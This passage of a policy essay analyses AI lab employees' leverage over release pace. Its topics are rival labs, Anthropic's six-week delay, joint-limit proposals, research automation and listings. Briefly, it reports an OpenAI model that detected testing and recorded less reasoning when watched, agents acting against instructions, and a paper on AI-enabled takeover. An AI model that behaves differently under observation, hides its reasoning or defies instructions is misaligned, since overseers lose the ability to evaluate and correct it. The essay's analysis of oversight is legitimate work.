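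Employees can also threaten to leave. Alexander reports that Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice, can help people who are thinking of quitting consider whether to demand a specific change first. Unlike a resignation, a threat gives the company something to gain by agreeing. But it also identifies the employee as a critic. Anyone who might later leak documents anonymously should get advice before complaining internally, because the company will look first at the people who complained.

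## Two limits on staff leverage: rival labs and automated research

Employees who threaten to leave unless their lab holds back a model will probably hear that a rival is about to release a similar one anyway. If that is true, the delay would hurt their company considerably but hardly change when the technology becomes available. The company may also need these employees less as AI systems do more of its research.

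### Why one lab's delay may not delay the field

Suppose a lab is four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and postpones its next model by six weeks. If the rival keeps to its own schedule, a model that good arrives only four weeks later, and the rival takes the lead. A lab in second place could wait six weeks without delaying the field.

Anthropic has made this argument about itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. OpenAI's safety framework reflects a similar concern. Since 2025, the company has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Under the framework, OpenAI would first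 confirm that the risks had really changed and announce what it was doing.

The same piece points out that a lab that waits can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. A delay may therefore please some employees and drive away others who want to work on the most capable models.

One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, used numbers to illustrate the belief that the world is safer if one's own company leads. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when your company builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but people at every lab can believe that their own company is the safest, and they can't all be correct.

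The argument from rivals also assumes that the labs behind would keep their pace if the leader slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, comparing Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models and pick up methods and datasets that American labs have already paid to develop. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind with nobody to follow. If all the US labs held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait roughly six months longer for models to learn from, so they might not gain much ground.

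That is a good answer to fears about China, but it works best if the American labs slow down together. If only Anthropic slows down, Chinese labs can still copy OpenAI.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run to improve security and alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The security work was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, WSOC-TV reported.

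Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of its safety work, Anthropic has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, and started replacing outside software with its own. Before using major changes to its methods in training, the company also checks whether they would make models harder to monitor. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had asked OpenAI for something similar.

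The report of alarm among Anthropic's staff can't have caused the company's decision to delay, because the delay was already in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, as Tech Trenches noted. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the alarm on 24 November, six days before the delay was announced. Anthropic mentioned the delay in its response to the report, according to BusinessToday.

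Earlier staff pressure might have contributed to the delay. Before the company filed the prospectus, Jacob Coxon resigned in September and some employees then urged executives to pause development. But the company said in the prospectus that it delayed to protect the weights from theft, whereas Coxon and his supporters mostly feared what the models might do. There is no public evidence that staff pressure made unwilling managers delay.

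Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw pauses in training at Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year as a direct result of the employees' July statement. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story", but hoped that next time labs would act before they lost control of something. Both companies were dealing with AI agents that had taken real-world actions against instructions, and these incidents are a simpler explanation for the pauses than the statement.

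### Where "two to three days" comes from

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" when comparing it with the gap between leading US companies, which is rarely more than a few months. Lifland instead estimated how much it would put off dangerous capabilities, and his median was only two to three days.

The estimate is so low because research continues during the delay. As a simplified example, suppose the new model would let the company's researchers work 5% faster than the current one does. In six weeks without it, they do 42 days' work instead of about 44, so they end up two days behind. If the new model would let them work 50% faster, they end up two weeks behind.

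These figures are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed. The example also assumes that later research can make up for a late training run. If a dangerous capability depended on finishing that run, it could arrive up to six weeks late.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that Anthropic's recurring 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would add about four months. They say the delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for Lifland's. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and four months is a third of the shorter period.

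### What a delay at one lab can still achieve

A short delay can make the next model safer even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Better security is especially useful in a race, since a competitor who steals the weights gets the model without training it. Employees who want time to fix a particular weakness can therefore ask for a delay without showing that it would slow the whole field.

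A company can also set an example. In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei argues that examples work better when the leading company sets them, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed, partly because neither lab has given evaluators all the access it promised. Protecting intellectual property turned out to be an obstacle. It is too early to know whether any rival will copy the training delay.

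Outsiders also need a way to confirm that a delay is real. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, an employee would probably blow the whistle. That argument relies heavily on employees who would be risking their jobs, but the possibility of a whistleblower makes it harder for Anthropic to fake a delay.

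### Proposals for joint limits

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a plan that began with evaluators inside companies, followed by cooperation among democratic governments and their AI industries, and then coordination with China. The November essay proposed a US law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
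- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit independent evaluators.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not kept up.

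Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland supports much of the proposed law but thinks it would fall well short. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, because making superintelligent AI safe may take many years and the US lead over China is much shorter.

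OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only when they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among eight possible next words. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so labs would promise not to go below an agreed figure until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

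Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a lab could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so scores badly on ordinary text. They still think the proposal would be better than nothing. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offered to collaborate but warned that limiting perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

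None of these limits is in force. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have influence because they can impose serious penalties, which evaluators invited in by a company cannot. Governments have given mixed signals. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei notes that the White House has since backed steps similar to Anthropic's on evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

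A binding joint limit would also give employees more bargaining power. In the earlier example, a one-month delay costs a lab $1 billion, and losing any one of the people who train its models would cost $100 million. If management thinks there is a 20% chance that they would leave, at least 51 of them have to threaten to quit. If rivals have to wait too, and the delay costs only $300 million because fewer customers switch, 16 are enough.

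Without a binding limit, staff could ask management to promise a delay provided that named rivals agree to the same one. Such a promise is easy to make and may never take effect. Tech Trenches described a conditional pledge that Anthropic made in June as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

### If AI can do the work of those who leave

Even a well-organised group has little power if the company can carry on without it. AI can weaken the threat to leave by letting the remaining staff cover for a missing researcher or helping a new recruit catch up sooner, even if it can't replace the researcher completely. In the bargaining model, both effects lower L, the company's loss from each departure.

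The table returns to the hundred people who train the models and want a one-month delay that would cost $1 billion.

| Cost of losing each person | Expected loss at a 20% chance that they leave | Chance of leaving at which management gives way |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2 billion | Above 10% |
| $50 million | $1 billion | Above 20% |
| $25 million | $500 million | Above 40% |
| $10 million | $200 million | None: even certain departure is not enough |

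If management sees a 20% chance that all hundred employees will leave, the threat fails once the cost of each departure has fallen by half. Once that cost has fallen by nine-tenths, management can refuse even if it is sure that all hundred will leave.

Automation may also raise the cost of the delay. If AI doubles the speed of research, a lab that stops for a month gives up what used to be two months' progress. If the delay then costs $2 billion, the original threat would fail at a 20% chance even if researchers were as hard to replace as before.

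But the hundred lose power only when AI can do the work without them. So far AI has mostly helped researchers do more, which makes each of them more valuable. If the doubling happens because every researcher gets twice as much done, each departure might cost $200 million instead of $100 million, and management would still give way at 10%.

### How much of the research AI does now

Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by mid-2026. According to Fudan University's summary of a report by the company, Claude's share had been below 10% before early 2025, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, because a team can write a lot of code that doesn't help.

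Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the progress more directly. They concluded on 5 November that the company was improving its models' scores on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as before, mostly with the help of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, which the company said could have helped competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

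METR published broader results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Public models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. These were mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Models do less well on work that requires more judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports how six recent models performed on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. Epoch mostly studies AI and does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from a lab's. Still, an experienced researcher's value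 probably comes largely from choosing what to try and recognising which result matters.

The gap may not last long. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if labs that made no effort to slow down were still far from it at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects it sooner. If either forecast is roughly right, many kinds of organising will take longer than the time employees have left to use their bargaining power. For example, a British union that lost a recognition vote might not get a second one before research is automated.

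### The last people a lab would need

As AI takes over routine research, the few people who direct it may become more important. Suppose ten people supervise work that a hundred used to do, and losing each of them would cost the lab $1 billion. If there is a 20% chance that they would leave, the expected loss is $2 billion. Ten people can also agree on a demand far more easily than a hundred.

Management could try to win over these ten people with retention bonuses of $50 million each, which would cost $500 million, half as much as the one-month delay. They would probably be senior managers, close to the chief executive and outside the protection of US labour law. They could have great influence if they wanted a slower pace, but the rest of the staff would have lost most of theirs.

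Safety researchers may be harder to replace. A lab can have an AI system run thousands of tests, but somebody has to decide whether to believe the results. 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The outside testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether the model was safe. Having another model with similar flaws judge the results would not solve the problem, so this may be one of the last jobs a careful lab automates.

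A less careful lab could automate safety judgement much earlier. OpenAI released Astra despite what its testers had said, which shows that a company can launch a model without an answer to the testers' question. Human safety judgement gives employees leverage only if managers, directors or the law require it.

### Leaders who no longer need their staff

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the political effects of automation. People who seize or abuse power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do the same work and obey whoever controls them, a leader no longer has to persuade anyone. The paper is mainly concerned with the takeover of a country, but it includes the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt one, because they could be the first to have such systems.

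The argument also applies to ordinary decisions inside a lab. A chief executive who wants to rush a launch today needs hundreds of people to prepare it, and some of them might object, warn the board or leave. If AI did nearly all of this work, staff would lose their power to refuse it. They would also lose their power to disclose a skipped test, because far fewer of them would know about it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders verify that nobody has secretly made a system loyal to one person. Such measures could restore part of the check that people now provide, but would do little about a rushed, lawful product launch.

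Automation would help a board as well. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors gave way because the company could not run without its staff. If AI systems could have kept it running, the directors might have replaced Altman and ignored the staff's letter. Control of an automated lab would depend on both who has legal authority over the systems and who can operate them. If those are different people, the directors could still lose to a chief executive who controls access to the computers.

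### Does a stock market listing weaken staff?

Some people expect employees to lose influence when a lab goes public, because outside investors want growth every quarter. Karpf notes that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI, but not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's listing. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

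At Anthropic, public shareholders can't outvote the founders on ordinary matters, so investors would have to influence the company mainly through the share price. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The listing brought in $81 billion, which would help the company survive a walkout, and the company can now pay replacement staff in shares that are easy to sell.

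Other effects of a listing favour employees. Once the limits on selling end, they can sell their vested shares on the open market and leave without waiting for a tender offer. A public threat to resign may also alarm investors. Anthropic was worth roughly $2 trillion when it listed, so a 1% fall in its share price would cut its value by about $20 billion, 20 times the cost of the one-month delay in the example. Shareholders would bear most of that loss, but they include the founders and many of the managers who would have to respond to the threat.

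Google's experience also suggests that being publicly traded doesn't by itself determine whether staff pressure works. Google had been public for 14 years when its employees helped end its part in Project Maven in 2018, and it was still public in 2026, when it signed a Pentagon agreement despite employees' objections. What had changed was the size of the protest and the consequences of refusing the Pentagon.

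Anthropic had been public for less than three weeks by early December, and its decision to delay its training run predated the listing. January will be a better test, because if the safety work isn't finished by then, the company will have to choose between extending the delay, with public shareholders watching, and starting the run anyway.
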